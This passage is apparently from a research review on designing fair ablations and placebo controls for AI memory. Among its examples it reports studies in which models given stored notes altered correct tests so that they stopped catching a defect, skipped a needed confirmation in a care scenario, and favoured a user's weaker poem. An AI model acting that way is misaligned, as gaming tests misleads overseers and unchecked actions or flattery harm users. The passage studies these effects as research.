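The table shows the change in accuracy for each group, excluding failed questions. "LB" marks versions from LongBench, a collection of long-document tests.

| Dataset | Recall reachable | Change where reachable | Change where unreachable |
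|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0% | – | −0.006 |
| GPQA | 27% | +0.087 | 0.000 |
| MMLU-Pro | 86% | −0.012 | 0.000 |
| LB-HotpotQA | 2% | 0.000 | +0.017 |
| LB-2WikiMultihopQA | 10% | −0.045 | +0.019 |
| LB-MuSiQue | 16% | −0.088 | +0.022 |

Across the unreachable questions, the change was +0.009, with an interval from −0.007 to +0.026. Recall returned nothing for these questions, so a clear difference would have meant something else differed between the arms. Across the 138 reachable questions, including two from an additional dataset, the change was −0.012, with an interval from −0.073 to +0.046. This result shows no sign of a benefit, but with so few questions it is compatible with moderate harm or a modest gain. The GPQA figure of +0.087 amounts to about two extra correct answers.

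A question can also be reachable without the recalled memory being useful. More than half of the reachable questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam whose questions share a lot of subject vocabulary. In LB-2WikiMultihopQA, the instructions wrapped around every question were often similar enough to trigger recall by themselves. Without this shared text, reachability fell from 10% to 1% in that dataset and from 24% to 20% overall. So the reachable group mostly tests whether reasoning about one exam question helps with another, rather than whether a model can remember a fact such as where a cup is.

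Jarmak recommends basing the main comparison on tasks where the memory had a real chance to return something relevant, and reporting the full set separately because coverage also matters to users. In one of her benchmarks, an agent worked on a task for 41 turns without calling the tool under test, so she removed that task from the comparison. She advises excluding tasks based on observed use and setting the exclusion rule before looking at outcomes.

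Selecting tasks by whether the agent used its memory can bias the comparison. If an agent opens its notes only when it is stuck, the selected tasks will be those where the memory-on run was going badly, and the memory-off run may look better on them for that reason alone. Son and colleagues avoided this bias because their reachability check depends on the questions and their order, not on how well either arm was doing.

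### Four conditions for a fair comparison

Son and colleagues obtained the 0.015 figure only after correcting four faults in their own measurements, and they derived a condition for future ablations from each one.

Memory can affect a comparison only if it runs, and in the researchers' earlier ablations the recall step never ran. Three other components had stopped working without raising an error. A client-side memory switch had no effect on agents running on the server. A component meant to reorder search results received "not found" errors and kept the existing order. A cost counter was outside the path that the benchmark used, and it put zeros in 38 published table cells. The researchers now recommend a counter for every component that a paper makes claims about, and a run summary that checks that each counter is above zero. Jarmak would also record how much text a component returned and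 when that text entered the model's context.

Runs have to be independent. The memory store had accumulated 48,915 traces covering 2,856 questions, and in one run all 100 questions already had a trace from an earlier run, so the system was retrieving its own earlier answers. On MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-step questions, scores rose with every rerun in all six groups of otherwise identical runs. Three groups had two runs and three had three, so random ordering would produce this pattern with probability (1/2)³ × (1/6)³, or about 0.0006. Correcting the fault lowered the score on one dataset from 0.2949 to 0.2282. Researchers can detect the problem in advance by searching the store with the test questions, since any match above the recall threshold is contamination.

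The two arms of the comparison should differ only in memory. The original memory switch also moved the program from a server to a local process and changed the source of evidence and the supporting software. On MMLU-Pro, memory appeared to raise accuracy by 0.370 because the team had fixed, in only one arm, the step that extracts the chosen letter from the model's answer. With the same extraction step in both arms, the gain was 0.010. The researchers suggest checking for unintended differences by saving and comparing the exact requests each arm sends, which should differ in only one field.

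Comparing the two arms' requests cannot reveal that the arms ran at different times. The memory-on arm ran first in all eight pairs, during a campaign of several days in which the servers slowed by a factor of about 3.5. Within each pair the two arms ran at nearly the same speed, so the slowdown doesn't explain why 23 questions failed with memory off and only 7 with memory on. In 20 of the 23, the system gave up after three attempts. All 20 came from one day, when the memory-on runs finished between 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. and the memory-off runs finished in the evening. The extra failures could be due to the memory setting, the order of the runs or the time of day. Separating these would require repeating the experiment with the order reversed in half of the pairs. The plan in *Memory as Infrastructure* has the same weakness, because its memory-on comparison period always comes first.

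In another comparison, a server outage caused 17 questions to fail during the memory-off run, compared with one failure in the memory-on run. Memory appeared to raise accuracy by 0.071, but the change was −0.006 when the failed questions were excluded. The researchers left this dataset out of the average because its questions overlapped with those in three other datasets. Including it would have moved the overall interval to between +0.001 and +0.065, so the outage would have made memory appear to have a statistically significant benefit.

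Finally, the effect has to exceed the noise floor, which is how much outcomes change when the same condition is run again. In one study, repeated runs on two datasets had standard deviations of 0.046 and 0.052, so a score could easily move by 0.09 or 0.10 without any change to the system. Every difference between architectures that the researchers had planned to report was smaller than that. They had previously estimated uncertainty by resampling questions within a single run, which misses variation between runs and gave a figure about half as large.

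Most of this noise may have come from leftover traces. When the researchers cleared the store before each run, the standard deviations fell to 0.003 and 0.007, and after another server repair, repeated runs gave identical scores. The scores still depend on which questions are sampled, even with 100 of them. In one comparison, the first system led 0.704 to 0.614 on 50 questions but trailed 0.622 to 0.646 on 100.

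There may be a fifth fault that Son and colleagues haven't found. They say their corrections moved scores in both directions, which they wouldn't expect if they had been tuning towards a preferred answer. This is some evidence against tuning, but an undiscovered fault could push scores either way, and the problem of run order is still unresolved.

### Memories that are never retrieved

A question may be reachable in general even though the one memory it needs is not. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, analyse this for individual memories. Let *P*(*m* | *q*) be the probability that a system retrieves memory *m* for question *q*, and let *U*ᵣ(*m* | *q*) be how much the expected score rises when *m* is among the retrieved memories. The value of having *m* in the store is then

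*U*(*m* | *q*) = *P*(*m* | *q*) × *U*ᵣ(*m* | *q*).

This has the same form as the intention-to-treat equation. The number of retrieved memories stays fixed, so when *m* is absent, the next-ranked memory takes its place. *U*ᵣ therefore compares *m* with that replacement.

If *P* is zero, *U* is zero however useful *m* would have been. Behnam and Wang prove that in this case, adding or deleting *m* while keeping the other memories fixed can't reveal *U*ᵣ. The search returns the same memories either way, so the model receives the same prompt and its answers don't depend on whether *m* is in the store. A useful memory and a useless one would produce identical data, and more trials wouldn't help. The calculation would return an estimate of zero for both, without any warning.

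To find out how common this is, they randomly dropped memories from the store, each with a probability of 10%, and had the search return the top six from the rest. They repeated this 90 times per question. On LongMemEval, the search never returned 61 of the 113 memories (54.0%) that the benchmark marks as required. On LoCoMo, it never returned the required memory in 66.9% of 359 question-memory pairs. The LongMemEval memories belong to 30 questions that each need several pieces of evidence, so the rate may be lower for simpler questions. The rate was 28.4% in Mem0, a deployed memory system, but Mem0 returns 20 memories per search rather than six.

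Retrieving only part of the evidence helped little on the LongMemEval questions. The proportion of correct answers stayed near 0.2 until the search found every required memory, then rose to 0.73.

### Changing exposure instead of the store

Randomly dropping memories left the retrieved set unchanged in 52.2% of trials, close to the 53% (0.9⁶) chance that all of the top six survive. A memory ranked 23rd can enter the top six only if at least 17 of the 22 above it are dropped, and the probability of that is below one in a hundred million.

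Behnam and Wang therefore intervene on exposure, meaning which memories the model sees. They fill two of the six places in the prompt with randomly assigned memories from a pool of about 32, and the search fills the other four. Over 90 trials, each memory in the pool gets five or six forced exposures. For each memory, they then compare the average score when it was present with the average when it was absent.

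One question asks which streaming service a user started using most recently, and the answer is Disney+. A required message, in which the user mentions a free trial of Disney+, ranked 23rd of 458. When memories were dropped from the store, all 90 prompts were identical, so the message's estimated value and standard error were both exactly zero. That zero does not measure the message's effect. Six forced exposures did produce a measurement, an estimate of +0.704 with a standard error of 0.329, though it is only about two standard errors from zero.

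The opposite problem arises when the search always returns a memory. For a question about how many babies the user's friends and family had had, a message about newborn twins ranked third and appeared in all 90 exposure trials, so there were no trials without it for comparison. Deleting it from the store gave an estimate of 0.014, with a standard error of 0.009. A third memory was sometimes present and sometimes absent under both methods. Its estimates were 0.1566 and 0.1563, but the standard error was 4.5 times larger with exposure.

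The overall results fit these examples. A required memory received a higher estimate than a non-required one 54% of the time when the researchers randomized the store, and 66% of the time when they randomized exposure. Among memories that the search returned in at least 80% of trials, the two figures were almost equal (65.5% and 65.8%). The gain from randomizing exposure therefore comes from memories that the search rarely or never returns.

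This doesn't yet give a practical way to value a whole store. Behnam and Wang used the benchmark's annotations to put the required memories in the pool, and the practical selection rules they tried found almost none of them. Deleting a memory also measures what the current system gains from it, whereas exposing the model to it measures how much it would help if retrieved, which is what someone improving the search needs to know. The Disney+ message may be valuable when the model sees it, but a user whose system never retrieves it gains nothing from it.

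A required memory can lower the model's score when it appears without the others. One question asks for the total hours a user spent gaming, which is 140. Showing the model a message that mentions 10 hours on one game lowered its score by an estimated 0.256 (standard error 0.065), because it tended to report the 10 hours as the total. Because a note's value depends on the other retrieved notes, an experimenter who swaps one note for a placebo should keep the others fixed.

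## Writing a placebo history for an agent that keeps notes

A substitute note must meet two conflicting requirements. It has to resemble the agent's real notes closely enough for the agent to treat it as one of them, and it must contain nothing that helps or misleads the agent. A passage about the weather is unlikely to affect how the agent does the task, but it doesn't look much like a real note. A note borrowed from a similar task looks more realistic but may help or mislead. There are five main options for the substitute.

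| Substitute | What it preserves | What it removes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank notes | The files, their names and the commands that open them | All the text | The agent has less to read and may react to finding nothing |
| Off-topic text | The presence of a note, plus length and format if the experimenter matches them | Task facts and general advice | A preference or an instruction in it may carry over to the task |
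| Scrambled text | The same words or characters | Grammar and most of the meaning | A short note may still give the answer, and the agent may treat the file as damaged |
| Notes from another task | Realistic style, length and authorship | Facts about this task | The agent may act on the other task's facts, or benefit from its general advice |
| The agent's own notes with the deciding fact changed | Almost everything | One fact | A false fact can do more harm than a missing one, and other lines may still reveal the true one |

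### Emptying the notes or borrowing another task's

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* tries both of these on the same runs. Its agent is a small language model that the researchers trained to save its progress in files, using reinforcement learning that rewarded success on its tasks. From time to time the system clears the prompt, and the agent has to continue from its notes. The agent does four kinds of task: shopping for a customer over six sessions, repairing software, answering research questions from a fixed collection of documents, and building machine-learning models.

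The researchers took runs in which the agent had written to its memory files before the first clearing. Immediately after the clearing, they copied each run into three branches. One branch kept the files, another kept the file names but emptied the contents, and the third received the contents of another run's files from the same kind of task, matched by length in bytes. All three branches had the same visible prompt, task state, remaining budget and random settings.

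Average success was 14.1 percentage points lower with blank notes than in the intact branch, and 11.5 points lower with the other run's notes, which the researchers call shuffled. Both substitutes lowered success on every kind of task. The largest drop with blank notes was 29.4 points, in shopping, and the largest with shuffled notes was 16.7 points, in research questions.

These results are good evidence that the agent's success depends on what its files contain. But the 11.5 points are not simply the value of the missing information. An agent that reads another customer's requirements no longer has its own customer's, and it may also go and buy the wrong product. On the other hand, the borrowed notes may include advice that applies to any task of the same kind, such as how the shop's search works. If these effects simply add up, then

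loss with blank notes = *s* + *g* + *e*

loss with shuffled notes = *s* + *m*

where *s* is the value of the facts about this task, *g* is the value of general advice, *e* is the cost of finding an empty file, and *m* is the harm done by another task's facts. The difference between the two losses is *g* + *e* − *m*. An average difference of 2.6 points could mean that all three are small, or that substantial harm from misleading facts nearly cancels substantial help from general advice. Since *m* can't be negative on this account, 11.5 points is an upper estimate of *s*.

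The shopping results suggest that *g* + *e* can be large. The biggest loss with shuffled notes was 16.7 points, so the shopping loss with shuffled notes was at least 12.7 points smaller than the loss with blank notes. Another customer's notes were apparently better than none, either because they contained useful general advice or because the empty files confused the agent. A fourth branch with off-topic text of the same length would help separate these explanations. Its loss should be about *s* + *g*, so subtracting it from the loss with blank notes would leave *e*.

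The 2.6-point gap between the averages may also be due to chance. When the researchers compared whole systems on all 512 test tasks, their 95% intervals extended about 3 points either side of the estimate. The branching experiment had fewer usable runs, since the prompt was cleared at least once in only 65% of runs.

Two details of the procedure affect how large the losses could be. The system normally makes the agent reread its main memory file after the prompt is cleared, but in this experiment the software reread the file and withheld the result from the agent in all three branches. The agent therefore saw the real or substituted text only if it opened a file again, and the losses include any runs in which it didn't. The swap also happened only once per run. In shopping, the prompt is cleared about five times, roughly once between sessions, so the agent had usually finished one session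 before the swap and could write new notes in the next.

Emptying an agent's files disrupts it much less than taking them away. When the researchers let the same trained agent use only its main memory file, its shopping success rate dropped from 97.1% to zero because it kept trying to write to files it could no longer use. This restriction lasted for the whole run, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 29.4 points. Still, most of the drop seems to come from blocking a habit rather than from losing particular facts. A blank-note condition should therefore leave the files in place and the commands working.

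### What borrowed notes bring with them

Even bad advice from a related task can help. In one case in *VibeMemBench*, two models received the same record from earlier work on the same software project, a single line describing a mistaken edit. Kimi K2.7 Code ignored the edit but used the file and function names to find the right part of the program, and it went from solving the task in one of four runs to all four. DeepSeek V4 Pro copied the mistake almost word for word and went from two solved runs to none.

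In another case the record was just a list of files, with no advice. Kimi used it as a starting point and went from zero solved runs to two, while DeepSeek was led to write an unnecessary new component and went from three to zero. The researchers picked cases with large and opposite changes, and four runs are few, so these examples can't show how often this happens. They do show that a record that seems useless as advice can still influence where an agent looks. Borrowing notes from a different project would reduce this problem, but the notes would look less like the agent's own.

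Borrowed notes can also carry habits. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to tell coding agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agents saved this in their notes, and the researchers loaded those notes into new sessions where acting without asking could do serious harm. In one session, a user asks the agent to cancel a home-care visit because family will be there, but the visit includes eye drops that the patient's son isn't trained to give.

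Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check in under 1% of runs. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of runs, depending on the set of scenarios, and Opus in 35% to 58%. An agent can apply "don't ask for confirmation" to a care visit even if the note was about a deleted to-do file. Such a note, used as a placebo, would have changed the agent's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the missing information.

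Careful reading may not catch every such note. The researchers had a model rate how far each note broadened the user's original instruction, but the ratings did not consistently predict how often agents acted unsafely. A sensible precaution is to remove standing instructions from borrowed notes, or use only notes whose instructions also appear in the real ones, and then test the result.

### Text about something else

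Off-topic text avoids most of these problems because it has no facts that an agent could mistake for facts about its task. *VibeMemBench* does this with its passage about dumplings and the weather. The benchmark has 111 coding tasks, each with a short summary of an earlier fix from the same project. The researchers kept only tasks on which such a summary had helped a different model, so the tasks favour memory. Three models each attempted every task four times with no memory, four times with the real summary and four times with the passage.

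| Model | Condition | Tasks solved | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No memory | 67.1% | 50.3 |
| | Real summary | 67.1% | 47.6 |
| | Off-topic passage | 63.7% | 47.1 |
| GLM-5 | No memory | 55.0% | 77.1 |
| | Real summary | 57.4% | 66.2 |
| | Off-topic passage | 54.3% | 69.3 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | No memory | 69.8% | 56.0 |
| | Real summary | 74.3% | 53.8 |
| | Off-topic passage | 69.1% | 55.9 |

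The passage lowered the success rate by 3.4, 0.7 and 0.7 points, but all three 95% intervals include zero. DeepSeek's interval runs from −8.1 to +1.4 points, so the passage may have had no effect or done substantial harm. The researchers conclude that inserted text alone reproduces none of the gains from the real summaries. This is true of the estimates, but the gains are also too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

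The choice of baseline matters, particularly for DeepSeek. The real summary raised its score by 3.4 points compared with the passage, but made no difference compared with no memory. Any inserted text may interfere slightly with DeepSeek's performance, with the content of the real summary making up for the loss, or the passage may have scored low by chance. An experiment that only switched memory off would have shown the zero gain and missed the difference between the summary and the passage.

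The placebo is more informative about the number of steps. GLM-5 took 10.9 fewer steps per run with the real summary and 7.8 fewer with a placebo passage about dumplings. DeepSeek saved slightly more steps with the passage than with the real summary. Only Kimi's saving nearly vanished with the passage, and it was small even with the real summary. For two of the three models, then, most or all of the apparent efficiency gain doesn't depend on useful content, such as knowledge of an earlier fix.

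Real summaries helped on tasks that a model had failed at least once without memory and hurt on tasks that it had always solved, so the researchers recommend inserting memories only where the model is likely to need them. Some of this pattern is inevitable, because a model that failed once by bad luck will tend to do better next time, and one that succeeded all four times cannot do better. The placebo passage produced the same pattern. On tasks with at least one failure, it added 7 solved runs for DeepSeek, 10 for GLM-5 and 6 for Kimi, compared with 26, 25 and 31 for the real summaries. So roughly a fifth to two-fifths of the gain on those tasks appears without any relevant information. The recommendation may still be right, but the placebo helps to estimate how much following it could improve results.

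### A control for length

*VibeMemBench* also specifies a control that uses irrelevant text with the same number of tokens as the real summary. This is stricter than the dumpling passage, but the paper reports no result for it. Some memory systems had inserted long stretches of raw transcript, often with lines that looked like instructions, and the agents had then solved fewer tasks. The researchers ran a separate length control to test whether the instructions caused the drop.

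The researchers took 62 cases in which a model had done worse with a record than without it. With the original records, the models succeeded in an average of 1.37 out of four runs. Deleting the lines that looked like instructions raised this to 1.97, and deleting the same number of other lines at random raised it to 1.85. Because random deletion helped nearly as much, the researchers concluded that the harm came from the volume of text. If they had tested only the first deletion, they would probably have attributed the harm to the instructions.

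The evidence against the instructions is convincing, but the evidence for volume is weaker. The researchers selected these cases because the models had done badly with the records, and they reused the original results instead of rerunning the untouched records. Some of those results were bad luck, and the models would have done better on a second attempt with nothing deleted. Rerunning the original records would have shown how much of the recovery was due to this. The comparison between the two deletions doesn't have this problem, since both used new runs.

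### The houseplant memory

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* comes closer to a matched placebo. Every memory is a short statement about the user, wrapped in the same tags and placed immediately before the question. The placebo, "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk," has about the same length and tone as "The user identifies as a Republican." It is a poorer match for the statement that the user distrusts the media, which is nearly three times as long.

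The houseplant had no detectable effect on average. Two models seemed to react to it, but chance could explain both results. Claude Opus 5.5 shifted towards right-leaning sources by 0.133, on a scale where changing one of three sources from left-leaning to right-leaning is a shift of 0.67. Claude Fable 5.1 included a particular right-leaning outlet among its first three sources 20 percentage points more often.

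Both responses are large compared with the effects the study was designed to find. The Republican memory shifted Opus by only 0.073, a little over half as much as the houseplant did. A memory that the user liked to read the right-leaning outlet made Fable cite it 34 points more often, and the houseplant's effect was more than half that size. With 50 pairs of answers per model, an experimenter who tested Opus alone could easily have reported a Republican effect without realising that an irrelevant sentence moved the same model further. The averages over all six models are much more trustworthy. On average, the Republican memory shifted sources by 0.125 compared with no memory and by 0.110 compared with the houseplant.

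A placebo can change a conclusion even when it has no detectable effect of its own. The statement that the user was a Democrat shifted sources to the left by 0.035 compared with no memory, and the interval just included zero (−0.072 to 0.002). Compared with the houseplant placebo, the shift was 0.052 and the interval excluded zero (−0.087 to −0.018). The true effect could be the same in both cases, but an experimenter who saw these numbers before choosing a baseline could decide whether to report an effect. The baseline therefore has to be chosen before the results are seen.

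Each study used a single placebo text throughout. If something about dumplings or houseplants affects a model, the effect will recur in every run, and more runs will only measure it more precisely. Using several off-topic texts would show whether the results depend on the wording.

### A note about knitting

An off-topic note is a placebo only if the agent has no reason to apply it. Liang and colleagues also studied notes from conversations in which a user was upset and wanted kindness. One user, who missed a friend who had moved abroad, mentioned that she had stopped showing people her knitting because she had felt picked apart the last time. In a later session, Claude Opus 4.8 had to choose the better of two poems, one of them labelled as the user's own. Without memory, it chose the user's poem in none of 40 replies. With notes from such conversations, it chose the user's poem in 26 of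 40. Four of those 40 replies were written with the knitting note, and Opus chose the user's poem in all four.

This note about knitting includes the instruction "Don't evaluate or 'size up' what she shares", which bears on judging her poem. A researcher who judged relevance by topic might still have accepted the note as a placebo, because knitting has nothing to do with poetry. About 48% of the notes from such conversations, across five models, contain an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work. The instruction in this note is at least as likely to have changed the answer as the subject of knitting, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. A note that said only that the user knits in the evenings would be a fairer test of off-topic text.

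The poem example is also extreme, and the researchers chose it as an illustration. Across 200 pairs of poems, notes from these conversations made the five models choose the user's weaker poem 26 to 35 percentage points more often. Notes from users who had suffered from uncritical feedback and wanted strictness made the models less likely to choose the user's poem, even when it was the stronger one. Both kinds of note came from the same memory tool and reached the model in the same way, so the mere presence of a note should not have pushed judgments in opposite directions.

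### Scrambling the notes or editing one fact

Scrambling is appealing because it keeps every word of the real note, but it may remove no information from a short one. Any competent language model can guess what "3 cup drawer in" means. Scrambling works better for long notes, where word order determines who did what to which file, though distinctive names and numbers remain.

Scrambling the letters as well removes the words, but it can also make the note much longer in tokens, even if the number of characters stays the same. Common words usually take one token each, while random strings of letters take several. An agent that finds gibberish in its notes may also conclude that the file is damaged and spend time investigating. Scrambled text is more useful as an additional test of whether an agent depends on the order of its notes than as the main placebo.

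Editing the agent's own notes changes the least. The experimenter can leave the rest of the sentence intact and either replace the deciding fact with a false one, to test whether the agent follows the note, or remove the fact, to measure how well the agent does without it.

Every copy of the fact can be hard to find. An agent that wrote "drawer 3" in one entry may have written "third from the top" in another, and a substitute that changes only one of them contradicts itself. The fact may also exist outside the notes. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* replaced the memory files but left ordinary task files alone, so an agent repairing software could still see its earlier edits in the code. This may partly explain why blank notes lowered scores by only 9 points on average outside shopping.

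### What to match

No placebo can match the real notes in every respect, but there are six properties that an experimenter can usually control:

- Length, counted in tokens with the tokenizer of the model under test. Matching bytes, as the coding-agent study did, is a reasonable approximation when both texts are ordinary notes in the same language, but not when one of them is scrambled.
- Format, including file names, headings and fields. If real notes have separate fields for the cause of a bug and its fix, the placebo should have them too.
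- Position in the prompt. Yang and colleagues found that moving a page could change whether it helped, so the placebo should occupy exactly the place of the note it replaces.
- Apparent source. An agent may trust its own records more than a stranger's. The sentence "My favorite color is blue" in *VibeMemBench* could hardly come from a coding agent's earlier work, although it appears in the block reserved for such experience.
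- Tone, especially anything emotional and anything that reads as an order. Plain statements are the safest, unless the real notes give orders.
- The number of entries. In one test with *VibeMemBench*, DeepSeek solved between 61.7% and 65.5% of tasks with one to five retrieved records, and there was no steady trend. That is weak evidence that the number matters, but matching it costs nothing.

An experiment by Liang and colleagues suggests that the format of an agent's memory can make a large difference. Their agents first spent ten sessions fixing outdated software tests, where changing the test was the right thing to do. They then faced correct tests that had caught a real defect in code the agents couldn't edit. In 82.3% of runs with the notes it had written during the ten sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the correct test so that it no longer detected the defect. It did so in 0.8% of runs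 with the raw transcripts of the same sessions, and in 3.2% with no memory.

The notes and the transcripts come from the same events, but they differ in more than layout. A typical note summarized ten repairs as an explicit rule to update the test, while the transcripts left the model to infer that rule. The placebo for a written note should be an unrelated note rather than an unrelated transcript, because the two kinds of memory can affect the same model very differently.

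### Four notes for the drawer task

Suppose the robot's memory file has three entries under the heading "Seen this morning". The table shows the real note and three substitutes. Corresponding entries have the same number of words, and the experimenter should also check their token counts.

| Version | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real note | The cabinet has four drawers, numbered from the top. | The user put the cup in drawer 3. | All the drawers were then shut. |
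| Fact withheld | The cabinet has four drawers, numbered from the top. | The user put the cup in a drawer. | All the drawers were then shut. |
| Off-topic | The hallway has four lamps, counted from the door. | The user hung the coat on a hook. | All the lamps were then lit. |
| Fact changed | The cabinet has four drawers, numbered from the top. | The user put the cup in drawer 1. | All the drawers were then shut. |

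Suppose a robot follows its notes when they name a drawer and guesses otherwise. It should find the cup every time with the real note, a quarter of the time with either of the next two, and never with the last. The difference in success rate between the real note and the version with the fact withheld is the content-specific effect of the drawer number, so that version is the best main placebo for this task. The off-topic version also removes the rest of the note, but this should make no further difference here, because the robot can see that the cabinet has four closed drawers and already knows that the cup is in one of them.

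The version with the changed fact shows whether the robot follows its note, so the experimenter should record how often it opens drawer 1. If the note is wrong on every trial, a robot that learns this can rule out the drawer named in the note.

The two versions that don't name a drawer may give different scores. A robot that reads "The user put the cup in a drawer" might notice the missing detail and stop to ask which drawer, while a robot that reads about lamps might just pick one. If it scores 10% with the first and 25% with the second, the drawer number appears to add 90 points or 75, depending on the placebo. Both figures are correct, but the larger one includes the robot's reaction to an incomplete note, and an experimenter who ran only one placebo wouldn't know that the reaction existed.

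## Replacing the state read from an internal memory

Choosing a neutral substitute for a recurrent state or a learned memory bank requires more theory than choosing a placebo note. An experimenter can edit a note such as "The user put the cup in drawer 3" so that it no longer names a drawer, but cannot tell by reading a vector of several hundred numbers whether it is neutral.

### Choosing a null value

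Let *r*(*x*) be the vector that the memory supplies on trial *x*, and let *f*(*x*, *a*) be the network's output when the experimenter replaces that vector with *a*. The intact output is *f*(*x*, *r*(*x*)). In the table, *X*′ is another trial, picked at random independently of *x*.

| Null value | *a* | What it leaves | What it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing from the memory | A value that the network may never have received |
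| Mean | E[*r*(*X*′)] | Whatever is the same on every trial in the average | A blend that resembles no real state |
| Resampled | *r*(*X*′) | Whatever is the same on every trial | The details of another trial |
| Counterfactual | *r*(π(*x*)), where π(*x*) is an edited copy of *x* | Everything that the edit kept | The details that the edit introduced |
| Optimal constant | The fixed *a* that changes the output least | Whatever is the same on every trial and useful | As little as any fixed value can |

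Replacing the state with zero is easy but hard to justify. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the zero point of an internal value is arbitrary, and that both zeros and random noise can take a network far from anything it encountered in training. Means and resampled values usually stay closer to normal, but they remove only the information that varies between trials. If the robot always works in the same kitchen, its average state still contains information about the kitchen, while zero removes that as well as the information about the drawer.

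The choice of trials to average therefore determines what information is removed. Averaging over many kitchens also removes information about which kitchen it is. If the trials all use one cabinet, the average removes only the information about which drawer holds the cup, provided the cup was in each drawer equally often. If the cup was in drawer 3 on 70% of those trials, the average will be weighted towards the state for drawer 3.

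An average over few trials can also retain the information it is meant to remove. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, averaged separately at each word position across prompts of different lengths. At the last position of the longest prompt, the average would have been that prompt's own value, so they pooled the late positions. Averaging a memory bank by place has the same problem if the robot has visited one of the places only once.

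In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms to reach a target seen through a camera. To test whether an arm used its recurrent layer, they proposed holding the layer's state at its average from normal operation rather than at zero. They avoided zero because a network may have learned to use the state as a constant offset. Zeroing such a state would hurt performance even though the state carries no memory, while holding it at its average would change nothing.

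They had a related problem with images. To find out which parts of a picture mattered to an arm, they blurred one region at a time, but some agents confused the blurred patch with the target. They therefore replaced the blur with the same region of an average image. A value can't serve as a null for a network if it resembles something that network responds to.

### Lost information and false information

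According to Li and Janson, a substitute can lower performance through deletion or spoofing. Deletion removes information that the original value carried. Spoofing inserts false information, which either makes the network treat the trial as a different one or contradicts information elsewhere in the network, making later values incoherent.

Their example is a choice between two answers, which could be two drawers. The intact network puts all its probability on the right one. If a substitute only deletes the information, a well-calibrated network splits its probability evenly. Its loss, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another), is then log 2, or about 0.69. If the substitute comes from a trial with the other answer, the network puts all its probability on the wrong one and the loss is infinite, although the network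 lacks the same fact in both cases. As with the four-drawer robot, accuracy alone would not distinguish the two cases if the experimenter chose donors at random.

The replacement *a* must be independent of the trial to capture deletion fully. Li and Janson call this total ablation, and zeros, means, resampled states and fixed constants all qualify. Adding noise to the original value is only a partial ablation. So is using a counterfactual state, because it shares most of its source with the original and may still carry some of the same information.

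Researchers often describe the danger as going "out of distribution", which means giving a network values unlike those in its training. Li and Janson argue that this criterion doesn't work well inside a network. One neuron's value can almost be predicted from its neighbours' values, so nearly any intervention creates a combination that never occurred. Some of these combinations are harmless because later layers respond to the old and new values in the same way. Even a natural donor state can spoof, by making the robot open the donor's drawer.

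### The best constant

Suppose that two null values are both independent of the trial, and one does more damage than the other. Lost information can't explain the extra damage, because both remove all the information. Li and Janson therefore use the constant that does the least damage:

*a*\* = argmin*ₐ* E[*L*(*f*(*X*, *a*), *f*(*X*, *r*(*X*)))]

where *L* is the loss of the altered output relative to the intact one. They search for *a*\* by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

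No other total ablation can have a lower expected loss than replacing the state with the best constant, *a*\*. Let *g*(*a*) be the expected loss with the constant *a*, so *g*(*a*\*) is the minimum. Resampling picks *a* at random, independently of the trial, so its expected loss is an average of *g* over the values it might pick, and that average can't be lower than *g*(*a*\*). Zero and the mean are single constants, so their expected losses can't be lower either.

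Li and Janson compared null values in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". They replaced the output of each of 156 components, one at a time.

| Null value | Average loss | Optimal constant's loss as a share of this, for the median component |
|---|---|---|
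| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual (other names in the same sentence) | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% |

For the median component, substituting zeros raised the loss about nine times as much as substituting the best constant, and substituting the mean raised it three times as much. Li and Janson conclude that earlier measurements mostly reflect false information. Substituting the counterfactual value raised the loss nearly the same amount as the best constant for the median component, but more than eight times as much on average, so a minority of components must account for most of the difference.

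The null value can also change which parts of a network appear to matter. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, Li and Janson studied the recall of facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They obscured the subject of the sentence, restored the normal output of a few layers, and measured how much of the lost probability of the right answer came back. When they obscured the subject with noise, no group of five attention layers at the last word recovered more than 20.2%. With an optimal constant, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant. Noise also reduced the average probability of the right answer less than the constant did, from 30.6% for the intact sentence to 12.3%, compared with 8.7% for the constant.

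In Lin and colleagues' terms, *a*\* makes *G*(∅), the network's shortfall without its memory, as small as the frozen network allows, but only as measured by the loss that *a*\* minimizes. Li and Janson's loss compares the altered output with the model's intact output. A researcher who reports success in finding cups should instead choose the constant that minimizes the error in finding cups. With that constant, the network may exploit base rates. If the cup is in drawer 3 on 40% of trials, a robot could score 40% with no information about the trial, so 25% would be the wrong baseline.

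A fitted constant needs separate data for fitting and testing, as Li and Janson used in the recall experiment (60% and 40%). It also has two weaknesses that more data won't fix. If every state the memory can produce encodes some drawer, there may be no value that represents not knowing, so even the best constant spoofs. The search can also find a value that activates a route to the answer that the network doesn't normally use. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because spare routes would waste capacity, but training can produce them, as it did in He and Wu's models, which have two routes for exchanging information.

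Blanking the memory on a random share of training examples can instead make zero a proper null value, because the network learns what a blank memory means. However, this training produces a different network. Li and Janson expect it to spread the same computation over more components, which would change the quantity the experimenter wanted to measure.

### Zeros with a matched control

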